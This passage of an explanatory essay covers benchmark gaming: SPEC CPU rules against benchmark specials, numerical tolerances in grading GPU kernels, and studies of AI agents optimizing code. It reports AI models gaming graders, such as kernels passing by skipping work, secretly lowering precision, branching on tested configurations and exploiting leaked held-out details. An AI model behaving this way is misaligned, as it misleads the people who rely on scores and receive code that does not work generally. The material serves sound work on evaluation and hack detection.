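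The benchmark may have represented real uses until a compiler treated it differently from them, a possibility this dilemma leaves out. SPEC uses Xalan as a sample from a much larger group of programs, and a sample is informative only if compilers treat it the same way as the rest. The mention of the dataset also weakens the defence, because if the transformation depended on the specific document SPEC supplies, even a company that runs Xalan all day might have gained nothing. But SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation or report measurements on other programs, so readers have to take the claim of narrow applicability on trust.

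### The 2026 definition

The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 are much more precise. They forbid any *benchmark special*, which SPEC defines as a performance method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A real-world program must be widely used, production-quality software that does a meaningful job. The definition of a benchmark special also covers *magic numbers*, fixed values built into a method, such as the number of times the compiler repeats a loop's body to save jumps.

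For compilers, a performance method is a single optimization together with all the checks that determine when it is legal and when it is worthwhile. This definition matters to the argument between Click and Mashey because it makes a recognizer that fires only on eqntott part of the method, so a vendor can't defend the recognizer by pointing to the general usefulness of vectorization.

SPEC then provides four tests. Tests A and B are meant to be objective, while C and D consist of indicators that SPEC's committee has to weigh.

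**Test A** establishes that a method is a benchmark special if anyone demonstrates one of the following:

- The method detects a signature, and SPEC-specific information such as a name, path, environment or symbol triggers it.
- The compiler contains parts of a benchmark's source code, input or output, or the compiler's own internal version of the benchmark or of the real-world program.
- The method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

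Experiments to find the best compiler flags don't count as such information. The test also doesn't prohibit checking the hardware at run time or using mathematical identities, such as the fact that multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

**Test B** establishes that a method is not a benchmark special. It requires evidence that the method takes effect on at least one independently written piece of real-world code and improves performance by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method enabled to the median with it disabled.

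Under **Test C**, a method may be a benchmark special if its preconditions are too specific to reasonably apply to real programs, if it wouldn't reasonably trigger and work in them, or if it is too specific to make them faster.

**Test D** lists signs that it is not:

- The optimization applies broadly across a common class of real programs, even if the best settings vary. SPEC's examples are repeating loop bodies and fetching data early.
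- It works on significantly different pieces of code, including other SPEC benchmarks.
- Any program gains more than 1.75% by the same ten-run comparison. A real-world program is the strongest evidence, then any other program, then a *demonstration test*, software written for the inquiry that may not derive from a SPEC benchmark.
- For every magic number, a similar value is close to the best choice for at least one real program.
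- The developers of a community compiler have accepted the method.

Tests A and B come first, and their results determine whether the committee needs the other two:

| | B demonstrated | B not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| **A demonstrated** | Weigh C and D | Benchmark special |
| **A not demonstrated** | Not a benchmark special | Weigh C and D |

SPEC must be able to review the source code, build scripts and inputs of any program offered as evidence. For C and D, nobody may design or alter a real-world program to resemble a benchmark. The committee also reserves the right to review cases in which the tests and the definition conflict.

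### One optimization in three versions

Suppose a SPEC benchmark spends most of its time searching a list of 1,037 words. A compiler team writes an optimization that compares eight letters at a time instead of one, wherever it can do so safely. The benchmark's run time falls from 200 seconds to 150, a 33% increase in speed (200/150 − 1). The program's output is the same for every input, so the as-if rule permits the change. Whether SPEC permits it depends on how the compiler decides when to apply it.

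In the first version, the compiler applies the optimization to any function called `spec_word_search`, the function's name in the benchmark. This is signature detection by a symbol, so it meets test A. No independent program uses the name, so the team can't meet test B, and the method is a benchmark special.

In the second version, the compiler ignores names and recognises the search loop itself, but only if the list has between 1,000 and 1,100 words. The team took those limits from the benchmark, and SPEC decides that this meets test A. The team then finds a widely used spelling checker with a list of 1,050 words. The median of ten runs is 80.0 seconds with the optimization off and 78.2 seconds with it on, an improvement of 80.0/78.2 − 1, or 2.3%. Any time below about 78.6 seconds would have been enough, so test B is met as well.

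The limits on the list's length look suspiciously specific. The spelling checker's gain counts in the team's favour, but the checker also searches many shorter lists, and lifting the limits cuts the checker's time to 74.0 seconds. A minimum of 1,000 words is therefore far from the best choice even for the team's own example. The committee would probably rule against the method, though a vendor could dispute the ruling at length.

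In the third version, the compiler optimizes searches of any list longer than 16 words, a limit the team chose by measuring ordinary programs. Nobody can meet test A. The spelling checker gains 80.0/74.0 − 1, or 8.1%, which meets test B. The method is allowed, and the vendor may publish a score that includes the full 33%.

### How broad is broad enough

A 1.75% gain on one real program is a low bar, arguably lower than the "class of programs" in the 1995 rules. That gain can also be much smaller than the gain on the benchmark. A method that doubled a benchmark's speed and made one independent program 2% faster would pass test B. The committee would not need to consider the difference between the two gains unless someone also met test A or the committee invoked its right to review edge cases.

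The requirement may be even easier to meet, because the real-world code can be any portion of a program. If a routine accounts for 2% of a program's running time, improving it by 1.75% saves about 0.03% of the total, which no user would notice.

Small gains can also be accidental. The experiments by Popescu and Lopes showed that a program can gain or lose a few per cent merely because its code has moved in memory. This could push a useless method past 1.75%. Taking the median of ten runs removes random disturbances, such as another program briefly using the processor, but it doesn't help if all ten runs use the same badly placed code. Testing several builds with the code in different positions would help.

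A stricter threshold would risk excluding general optimizations that produce only small speedups. An optimization that makes thousands of programs 1% faster is plainly general, but it fails test B. SPEC treats that failure as inconclusive, so the committee can still consider how widely the method applies.

Whether a gain is concentrated in one benchmark is also a poor guide to whether the optimization is legitimate. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared the 2026 suites compiled with LLVM 20.1.8 and 22.1.4. Most of the integer benchmarks hardly changed, but sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data, became 63% faster on an Intel machine, 90% on an AMD one and 129% on an NVIDIA one. The throughput suite has 14 integer benchmarks, so a 63% gain in sealcrypto alone raises the overall score by about 3.6%, nearly all of the Intel machine's 4% gain.

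These figures look like the result of targeting, but they would look the same if sealcrypto contained a lot of code that a general improvement helps, as matrix300 did. ServeTheHome couldn't tell which of LLVM's many changes was responsible. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to isolate that change, switch it on and off, and try it on independent encryption software.

SPEC's criterion also doesn't rule out narrow optimization as such. If a company pays a compiler team to speed up its payroll program, and the result helps no other program, the company still gets what it paid for. The speedup does have to carry over to next month's salaries, which will differ from this month's. The same work becomes objectionable only when someone uses it to raise a score that other people read as a prediction about their own programs.

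### Why testers may tune flags

SPEC uses the term *flag mining* for trying hundreds of combinations of compiler flags and keeping the fastest. This uses information from the benchmark, just as a magic number hidden in the compiler does. Suppose a benchmark runs fastest when the compiler repeats each loop's body 12 times. If the compiler's makers build in the number 12 for that reason, SPEC can investigate whether it suits any real program, but SPEC allows a tester to find the number by experiment and pass it as a flag.

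The difference is justified because the tester has to disclose the flags, and any customer can run the same kind of search on a different program. The search is the second step of Mashey's ladder, and its procedure, rather than the number 12, carries over to other programs. A value hidden in the compiler gives the customer no procedure to repeat. Testers also can't use the flags to enable a benchmark special, because every optimization the flags switch on has to satisfy the same rules, and no flag may contain the name of a benchmark's files, variables or functions.

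Few customers will do this much work, so SPEC publishes two kinds of score. For a *peak* score, the tester may choose different flags for each benchmark. For the compulsory *base* score, the tester must use the same flags for all benchmarks in the same suite and language, apart from approved exceptions needed to make a program work. If a setting speeds up one benchmark but slows down the others, the slowdowns therefore count against the base score. The 1995 rules also limited the base score to four optimization flags.

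Peak scores may also use *feedback-directed optimization*, in which the compiler recompiles the program using data collected during a trial run. The trial must use a separate training input that SPEC supplies, not the input that determines the score. The scored input therefore works much like a held-out input, except that the tester has a copy of it, so SPEC has to rely on testers to follow the rule. The same concern applies to tools that rewrite a program in memory while it runs, so SPEC lets them adapt to the scored input during a run but not carry anything over to the next run of the same benchmark.

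## Numerical tolerance: how much a faster program may change the answer

Graders of AI-written code, like SPEC's tools, often accept output that is only close to the expected output, because a legitimate optimization can change the last digits of an answer. The *tolerance* is the largest numerical error a grader accepts between a program's output and the reference output. It is also slack, because a program can do less work and still pass if the resulting error stays within the tolerance.

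### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, called single precision or FP32, keeps about seven. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. Suppose a program adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

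On the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999. The nearest number the format can hold is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

A compiled program that prints 0 doesn't refine a source program that prints 1. GCC and Clang therefore keep the written order of floating-point additions unless the programmer permits otherwise, usually with a *fast-math* flag. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) explains that such flags let the compiler regroup sums, merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, and replace a division with multiplication by a reciprocal. SPEC's allowance for mathematical identities also leaves room for regrouping, as long as the benchmark's output still passes.

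The permission is valuable because modern hardware can do many additions at once. To sum 1,000 numbers, a processor can keep four running totals and combine them at the end, which changes the order of the additions. A *GPU kernel*, a small, heavily used routine that runs on a graphics processor, may divide one sum among thousands of threads. Its author has to choose an order, and the reference program's order isn't automatically the correct one, because that program rounds its results too.

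### Choosing a tolerance

An *absolute* tolerance limits the size of the error itself, while a *relative* tolerance limits the error as a fraction of the correct value. Graders often combine them and accept an output *x* if

|*x* − *x*ref| ≤ atol + rtol × |*x*ref|,

where *x*ref is the reference output, atol the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. If both are 0.0001 and the reference is 2, any answer between 1.9997 and 2.0003 passes. The absolute part is there for values near zero, where a purely relative tolerance would allow almost no error.

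KernelBench is a set of 250 problems in which language models write GPU kernels to replace code from the machine-learning library PyTorch. It sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for FP32 and to 0.01 for FP16 and BF16, two 16-bit formats with only two or three significant digits. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a problem where these tolerances are far too loose. The kernel must compute a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct answer is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Two generated kernels passed by skipping work, and a checker that looked for forbidden library calls missed them because they made none.

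A tolerance that is too loose for one operation can be too strict for another. *MKEvolve* (2026) measured the largest errors of correct GPU kernels and found about 0.00003 for a BF16 softmax but 0.5 for a BF16 matrix multiplication. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is over 300 times the softmax error but only a fiftieth of the matrix multiplication error. The relative part of the tolerance allows more error when the outputs are large, but it can't make the test stricter when they are small. *MKEvolve* instead sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the errors in 20 runs of a correct version.

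Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that optimize scientific and machine-learning code, calculate the allowance from the way rounding errors accumulate. Their absolute tolerance is always at least

ε × √ℓ × (largest absolute value in the reference output).

Here ℓ is the number of terms in each sum. The *machine epsilon*, ε, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format used for adding. In single precision it is 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012. The formula uses the square root because numbers are rounded up about as often as down, so the errors largely cancel, much as heads and tails usually differ by only about 100 after 10,000 coin tosses.

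For a single-precision sum of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) terms, the allowance is 2⁻²³ × √(2²⁰) = 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, times the largest reference value. If every rounding error had the same sign, the total error could be about 1,000 times the allowance, but this is extremely unlikely when the errors are independent.

A fixed absolute tolerance of 0.0001 is close to this allowance only when the largest value happens to be near 1:

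| Largest reference value | Allowance from the formula | A fixed 0.0001 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000012 | about 800 times looser |
| 1 | 0.00012 | slightly stricter |
| 524,288 | 64 | 640,000 times stricter |

The last row is realistic, since a million random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to about half a million. Single-precision numbers of that size are about 0.03 apart, so only an exact match would pass an absolute tolerance of 0.0001 on its own.

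For FP32, Budanaz and colleagues set a minimum absolute tolerance of 0.00001 and add a relative tolerance of 0.001. The softmax kernel that returns zeros would still pass this test, since each error is only 0.0000025. They catch such cases with a second check, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all outputs and requires it to be at most 0.1% of the result of the same calculation on the reference outputs. An output of all zeros fails this check because its error is 100%.

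The formula also fails when large numbers cancel. Reordering the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 can produce an error of 1, which is as large as the reference value. Budanaz and colleagues found that cancellation made it impossible to distinguish sound reorderings from wrong answers on some inputs inherited from older test suites, so they designed inputs and tolerances together. They then corrupted every kernel's correct output in 17 ways. With the tolerances from their experiments, the grader accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs for small loops and 7.0% for scientific programs. The check on the whole output reduced the rate for scientific programs to 3.2%.

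### A stricter tolerance can raise the reported speed

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, graded kernels from seven language models at two tolerances, 0.001 and 0.0001. On the 100 problems that involve a single operation, GPT-5.5 had these results:

| Tolerance | Problems solved | Average speed compared with PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.90 times |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 1.25 times |

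Under the stricter test, the model's average speed rose from below PyTorch's to above it, although no kernel became faster. The average includes only problems with a correct kernel, and the stricter test removed 16 of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, these were mostly operations with very long sums, whose ordinary rounding error is close to 0.0001 and whose kernels tended to be slow. The averages are geometric means, so if the other 83 problems kept the same kernels, the kernels for the 16 removed problems must have averaged about 0.16 times PyTorch's speed. Claude Opus 4.7's average also rose, from 0.46 to 0.85 times PyTorch's speed, while its share of solved problems fell from 95% to 71%.

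Zhang and colleagues therefore use a tolerance of 0.001. Their reasoning resembles the formula in *HPCAgent-Bench*. They expect an error of about 0.00012 from a sum of a million terms, and up to 0.0006 when a kernel chains several such operations.

A tolerance loose enough to pass correct kernels can also pass wrong ones. In one problem, a kernel must compute an average over a 32,768 by 32,768 table in which each column has its own target of +1 or −1. A kernel from the model Kimi K2.6 used each row's target instead. This gives the wrong answer for most tables, but on random test data the two averages were within 0.001 of each other, so the kernel passed. It was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. No threshold would fix this test well, because the two answers converge as the random table grows. Inputs with a visible pattern in the rows or columns would expose the mistake.

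### What accepted errors do inside a model

Most people who want a faster GPU kernel will run it as part of a larger model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put 1,160 published kernels that pass at KernelBench's tolerances into 13 models that answer questions, classify images or transcribe speech. In each of 2,739 trials, they replaced one operation and compared the model's final answers before and after.

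At least one answer changed in 55.28% of the trials, and in 41.66% at least one correct answer became wrong. But in the median trial only 0.07% of the answers changed, and in 94.7% of trials accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point. Across the trials in which a kernel changed 1% of the answers or fewer, 95.5% of the changes were on inputs where the model had been nearly undecided, with its two leading answers within five percentage points of each other.

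Accuracy can hide these changes because some wrong answers become right. Wang and colleagues added small random errors to the original kernels. In one test of an image classifier, errors of up to 0.01 changed 18.57% of the labels, yet accuracy rose by 0.4 points. An owner who cares only about average accuracy could accept this, but it would break a promise to customers that an update wouldn't change their results.

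Errors of the same size also mattered much more in some parts of a model than in others. In the language model Gemma-4-12B, errors of up to 0.01 after one normalization step changed 73.6% of the answers to an exam, while errors of that size in the final layer changed none. A single threshold for all operations is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a particular model. Wang and colleagues didn't test how the results would change with other thresholds, so they don't recommend a safe one.

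In 11 trials accuracy fell by more than 50 points, and in the worst it fell from 67.0% to 5.5%. At least some of these failures had little to do with small rounding errors. In one setting, two of three accepted kernels for the final layer of Gemma-4-E4B produced infinite or invalid scores on 840 of 1,000 questions, while the third changed no answers. Such scores would fail at any ordinary tolerance, but the test inputs had not triggered them.

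### Checks that need no tolerance

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) built twelve checks, several of which compare outputs exactly. One runs a kernel five times on the same input and requires identical bytes. Another inserts infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the floating-point result of operations such as 0/0) into the input and requires the kernel's output to have infinities and NaNs in the same places as the reference output.

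Shah and Shrestha applied ten of the verifier's twelve checks to 2,638 kernels from a public collection, each with a speed-up recorded by the system that produced it. Of these kernels, 39.5% failed an exact check or could not run properly. One matrix multiplication, with a recorded speed-up of 4.04 times, returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the result of the first. When they also counted the checks that use tolerances, 62.1% of the kernels had at least one violation. KernelBench's usual test, with a tolerance of 0.01 and five random inputs, accepted 1,487 kernels that the twelve-check verifier rejected.

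Without the check on NaNs and infinities, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%. A kernel can fail this check simply because of which library function it uses. ReLU, for example, is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. PyTorch's version returns NaN if the input is NaN, but a GPU kernel that computes ReLU with `fmaxf(x, 0)` returns 0. Shah and Shrestha count this kind of change as a violation because the kernel is supposed to replace a specific PyTorch module, and because a NaN during training is often the first sign of a problem. Zhang and colleagues found similar cases when they asked two language models to review fast kernels, and described these cases as arguable correctness issues rather than deliberate exploitation.

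An exact check removes the argument about the threshold, but someone still has to decide whether the effect belongs to the specification. If a model never produces a NaN, its owner may reasonably prefer the faster function. Someone also has to decide whether the specification requires repeatability. Some kernels let threads add their results to a total in whatever order they finish, so the last digits differ from run to run. The exact check rejects such a kernel, even though every order may be sound. These kernels seem to be uncommon, since Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found only one kernel among 100 that added floating-point numbers this way.

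### Proving that two kernels do the same algebra

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues avoid thresholds by a different route. Their system, RESOLVE, tries to prove that the reference and the optimized kernel would give the same result if computers had unlimited precision. It works in four steps:

1. RESOLVE runs each kernel repeatedly, delaying some threads, to check that timing doesn't affect its output.
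2. If the outputs of the two kernels differ, an AI agent rewrites each kernel in a simpler form with as little parallel work as possible. The rewritten version must match its original bit for bit on every test.
3. Agents translate both simplified kernels into a language designed for proofs, and test these translations bit for bit as well.
4. An agent writes an algebraic specification from the reference alone, and agents then prove that both translations satisfy it.

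The optimized kernel can't affect the specification, and a proof checker rejects any faulty proof. In this system, (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) meet the same specification because they are equal as real numbers.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write optimized kernels for 100 KernelBench problems and kept only those that passed the benchmark's tolerance tests. Two of the accepted kernels were empty, and fifteen others matched the reference exactly. The researchers took 14 of the remaining 83 through the whole process and proved 11. The median time was 143 minutes per kernel.

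Two of the three failures involved instructions that the proof language didn't yet support. In the third, the kernel computed a sigmoid, a function based on the exponential eˣ, but replaced the exponential with a Taylor approximation, which adds up only the first few terms of an infinite series. RESOLVE can't prove such a kernel equivalent, however small its error, because the two formulas define different functions. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues avoid calling the kernel wrong. Deciding whether it is wrong would require a limit on the error, which they set out to do without.

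Programs can also be algebraically equal but differ in numerical accuracy. One formula for variance subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. For 10,000 and 10,002, it gives the correct answer of 1 in exact arithmetic, but in single precision both terms round to 100,020,000 and the result is 0. Zhang and colleagues found this formula in a kernel by GPT-5.5 that passed the standard test but was off by as much as 0.236 when they tripled the inputs. A proof about real numbers doesn't rule out this formula or show whether a kernel kept its running totals in 32 bits or 16. RESOLVE's method therefore needs a separate check on numerical error, even for kernels it can prove equivalent.

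### Error spent on purpose

An optimizer can stay within the tolerance in two ways. It can reorder the same arithmetic without changing its precision. The error is then a side effect, and its likely size depends on the number format and the number of terms. It can also switch to arithmetic that takes less compute and rely on the tolerance to cover the difference.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, reports that the second approach was the most common exploit among its agents. In 259 submissions, 6.4% of the total, the agent computed in a lower precision than the task required, such as FP16, and then converted the result to the expected format. Converting the result to FP32 does not restore the lost precision.

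Reducing precision is especially risky in a running total. Suppose a kernel counts 4,096 items by adding 1 each time and keeps the total in FP16. Above 2,048, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048 and the total stays there, at half the correct count. A test with 1,000 items would still give the right answer. Shah and Shrestha checked whether kernels with FP16 inputs kept the total in FP32, and 352 failed, or 13.8% of the kernels to which the check applied. Some of these failures may be mistakes rather than attempts to save time, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which.

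The source of an error matters even when the error is within the tolerance, because a grader measures the error only on its own inputs. The estimate for reordering carries over fairly well to other inputs of the same length if large numbers don't cancel, but the error from a shortcut may not carry over at all. For example, FP16 can't hold a number above 65,504, so a kernel that uses it may pass with inputs between 0 and 1 but return infinity on an owner's real data.

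Lower precision can also be a legitimate optimization. Recent NVIDIA processors have a mode called TF32, which speeds up FP32 matrix multiplication by keeping fewer digits of each input. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, and Zhang and colleagues say it makes some multiplications up to eight times faster, with negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks. They turned it on for the PyTorch baseline as well. Otherwise, a generated kernel could appear much faster merely because it used TF32 and the baseline didn't.

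Budanaz and colleagues let a submission request its inputs in another precision, so an agent can use faster arithmetic without hiding it. Their grader converts the data before timing starts and still checks the answer against the tolerance for the task's own precision. Shah and Shrestha instead require a kernel to meet only the precision it declares.

Disclosing a loss of precision makes it acceptable if the person affected by the error can still refuse it. If an agent tells the owner of an image classifier that a kernel uses FP16, runs 1.8 times as fast and changed 4 labels out of 3,000, the owner can decide whether that is a good trade. A comment in the source code isn't adequate disclosure for a public ranking, because readers see the speed but not the comment. And if the task explicitly requires FP32 arithmetic, an agent that uses FP16 hasn't done the task, even if it admits to the change.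 An agent that can't ask whether lower precision is acceptable can submit the full-precision version and mention how much faster the lower-precision one would be.

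## AI agents that optimize code: what the measurements found

An AI agent that optimizes code usually changes the program, gets a score from a grader for how fast the new version ran, and tries again. Several research groups have checked how often the resulting speedups are real. Some ran the finished program on held-out inputs, some had another language model read the code, and others installed the program in a larger system and timed that system. The rates they report differ widely, partly because they count different things.

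### A search for faster kernels

The experiment closest to the compiler disputes comes from Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*. It uses 22 GPU kernels for Apple computers, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed them up. Each search started from a correct but unoptimized kernel and repeated four steps:

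1. The model receives the task description, the best kernel so far and the latest results, and writes a new version.
2. The grader runs the new version on a few configurations, usually three, such as three input sizes.
3. A wrong answer on any configuration makes the score zero. Otherwise the score is the geometric mean, over the configurations, of the fraction of the hardware's top speed that the kernel reached.
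4. The new version replaces the best one if its score is higher.

After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning kernel on a held-out configuration with a new size, a different cryptographic setting or a different data distribution. The models never saw these results, and no prompt encouraged them to game the score. The task descriptions required kernels that read settings such as size at run time and work for any value.

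Of the 65 searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the tested configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not transfer: on the held-out configuration, the kernel either gave wrong answers or was less than 5% faster than the original. The other 37 gains transferred, some almost perfectly. One of Opus 4.7's kernels, which does elliptic-curve arithmetic, was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the tested curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one.

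### Fast for two tables, slow for three

The clearest failure involved sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies *d* tables of numbers together entry by entry and adds up the results. Every tested configuration had *d* = 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with this structure:

```c
if (d == 2) {
    /* three multiplications, written out by hand */
} else {
    /* a general loop for every other d */
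}
```

In its own note, the model labeled the first branch "the benchmark case". With *d* = 2, the final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original. On the held-out configuration, which had *d* = 3 and used a different prime number for its arithmetic, the kernel ran at 0.90 times the original speed. The answers were correct in both cases.

The task description forbade hard-coding settings such as *d*. The kernel meets this rule because it reads *d* when it runs, but it then branches on the value. It therefore fingerprints the benchmark without using its name or a hidden file.

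GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel was 10.1 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one, so the held-out configuration wasn't unreasonably hard. When Gallego repeated the Opus search, a similar failure occurred without the `d == 2` test. The model tuned multiplication for the tested prime and left the code for the other prime unchanged. That kernel ran at 5.3 times the original speed on the tested configurations but 0.89 times on the held-out one.

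Writing separate code for special cases can be legitimate. In a hashing task, the description allowed an internal state of two, three or four numbers, but the search tested only the three-number state. Opus 4.7 wrote a branch for each size and tuned them all equally. Gallego counts this as a genuine improvement because the kernel has a fast branch for every size the specification allows. The sumcheck kernel, by contrast, was tuned for the one case that raised the score.

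The gain in the hashing task was small, at 1.63 times the original speed on the tested size and 1.06 times on the held-out one. A second task, whose description named two message widths, is a clearer example. Opus used one well-tuned routine for both widths, and it ran 17.3 times as fast as the original on the tested width and 17.5 times as fast on the other.

The sumcheck kernel's eightfold gain is real for someone who only ever needs *d* = 2. Being specialized to that case counts against the kernel here because the task asked for code that works well in general.

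### Why the gains disappeared

Gallego graded each failure by its cause, and also graded four kernels that passed the held-out check for a bad reason:

| Grade | What happened | Kernels | Example: speed where tested, then held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The kernel favoured the tested configurations and was slow, though usually correct, elsewhere | 9 | Sumcheck: 8.14, then 0.90 |
| B | Code that the search never ran gave wrong answers | 2 | Statistical sampling: 10.6, then wrong |
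| C | The task description revealed the held-out configuration, and the kernel had a branch for it | 4, all counted as transfers | Keccak hashing: 10.4, then 15.7 |
| D | The method suited the sizes or distribution of the test data | 3 | Sorting curve points into buckets: 6.87, then 1.02 |
| Benign | The hardware was already near its limit on the held-out configuration | 2 | Wave simulation: 1.26, then 1.00 |

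In the sampling task, Opus 4.7 wrote separate versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three it was tested on, and used the 32-dimensional version for any other number. The held-out problem had 24 dimensions, so the code gave a wrong answer. The bucket kernel assumed data would spread evenly, so it slowed down when a single bucket received about 38% of the traffic. The kernel's code has no branch that checks for anything suspicious.

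One grade A case is hard to call gaming. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table, which made the tested configuration 2.10 times as fast. The held-out configuration uses the routine so many times at once that the processor runs out of registers, so the change cut its speed to 0.34 times the original. Opus never mentioned that configuration in its reasoning over ten rounds. A human programmer who profiled only the tested case could easily have made the same mistake. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus found no improvement.

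Claude Fable 5 assigned the grades, citing specific code and measurements for each, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model, without seeing those grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases, or on 18 if kernels are classed only as gamed or benign. Most disagreements were about borderline cases like the multiplication table.

The headline rate of 30% depends heavily on which grades count. Grade A alone makes up 17% of the 53 successful searches. Adding grades B, C and D brings the figure to 34%, which is higher than the headline rate because it includes the grade C kernels, which passed. With only 53 searches, the 30% would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 44%, even if the searches were independent. All of them ran on one type of chip.

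### When the task description reveals the check

In the grade C cases, models wrote branches for the held-out configuration, which three of the cryptography task descriptions had mentioned by mistake. A model could therefore write such a branch without ever seeing a result. To test whether the mention caused the branches, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the revealing details removed.

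Four of the nine winning kernels had a branch for the held-out configuration when the details were present, and all four branches disappeared when the details were removed. One new branch appeared, in a GPT-5.5 kernel that tuned every width in a range and transferred well. The range included the held-out width, which is standard in published cryptography. Hiding a configuration therefore gives little protection if a model can guess it from a public standard.

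The effect on transfer is much less clear. Seven of the nine kernels written with the details passed the held-out check, as did eight of the nine written without them. Gallego emphasizes a lattice-cryptography task, where the held-out speed of GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original without the details. But on the same task, Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17 times, and Opus's went from producing wrong answers to running at 2.29 times the original speed. With one search per condition, chance could explain any of these changes. The experiment shows convincingly that models use a disclosed configuration, but not that hiding it affects how well their kernels generalize.

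### How much feedback a score can survive

Gallego also proves a limit on how far anyone can trust a score after a program has been tuned against it. Suppose an evaluator draws *N* configurations at random, the score on each lies in a range of width *B*, and the grader gives the optimizer *k* bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the program's true average score is no lower than its measured score minus

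*r* = *B* × √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*)).

Ten rounds of "better" or "not better" feedback give *k* = 10 bits. With three configurations and 95% confidence, the error bound *r* is 1.33*B*. Since a score can't be off by more than its range *B*, this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The actual grader also reported speeds, which contain far more information than verdicts alone.

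The formula doesn't depend on the optimizer's intentions, so it applies equally to a cheat and to an honest engineer who keeps whatever scores best. It limits how misleading the score could be but doesn't predict how misleading it will be. Most of Gallego's kernels transferred even though the formula gave no guarantee.

### GSO and its hack detector

Running a program on new inputs can't reveal that it has lost a feature nobody tests. For larger programs, the benchmark GSO (Global Software Optimization) also has a language model read the code. *GSO* (2025) describes 102 tasks from 10 real codebases. Each task gives an agent a snapshot of the codebase, a script to build it, and tests of speed and correctness. The target comes from a change that a human expert made to speed up the same code.

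A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. For example, if the expert cut a job from 10 seconds to 5, a speedup of 2, the agent needs a speedup of at least 1.9, which means finishing the job in about 5.3 seconds or less.

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) added a system called HackDetector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric for distinguishing improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judges each agent's patch several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

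On average, the detector judged 30% of the models' attempts to be hacks. The correctness tests caught about two in five of these hacks, and the rest, 18% of all attempts, passed. For the worst models, such as OpenAI's o3, hacks that passed the tests made up 30% of attempts. The article's opening line, that up to 30% of a model's attempts are hacks that the tests miss, refers to these models and not the average.

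Few of these hacks would have earned a point, because most didn't come close to the expert's speed. At the 95% threshold, only 1 to 5% of attempts were successful hacks, but excluding them dropped o3 from second place to sixth.

Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of flagged patches by hand and used what they learned to adjust the detector and its rubric. They give no error rate. Their check can't show how many hacks the detector missed, because it covered only flagged patches. It is also a poor test of the detector, because they used the same patches to tune it.

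Majority voting helps less than it seems to. If each of five votes were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But all the votes come from one model reading one rubric, so a flaw in the rubric that causes one wrong vote will probably cause others. Shetty and Jain acknowledge that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as a hack.

### A fairer comparison

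A speedup can mislead even when the agent has done nothing wrong, because it also depends on the program used for comparison. Under KernelBench's usual rules, GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use the faster TF32 arithmetic and tested each kernel on three more sets of inputs, made by tripling the original numbers, dividing them by 100 or reversing their signs. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and none of the seven models they tested beat PyTorch on average.

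Most of that drop came from the fairer baseline, not from gaming. On tasks that chain several operations, the new baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the new baseline brought it to 0.90.

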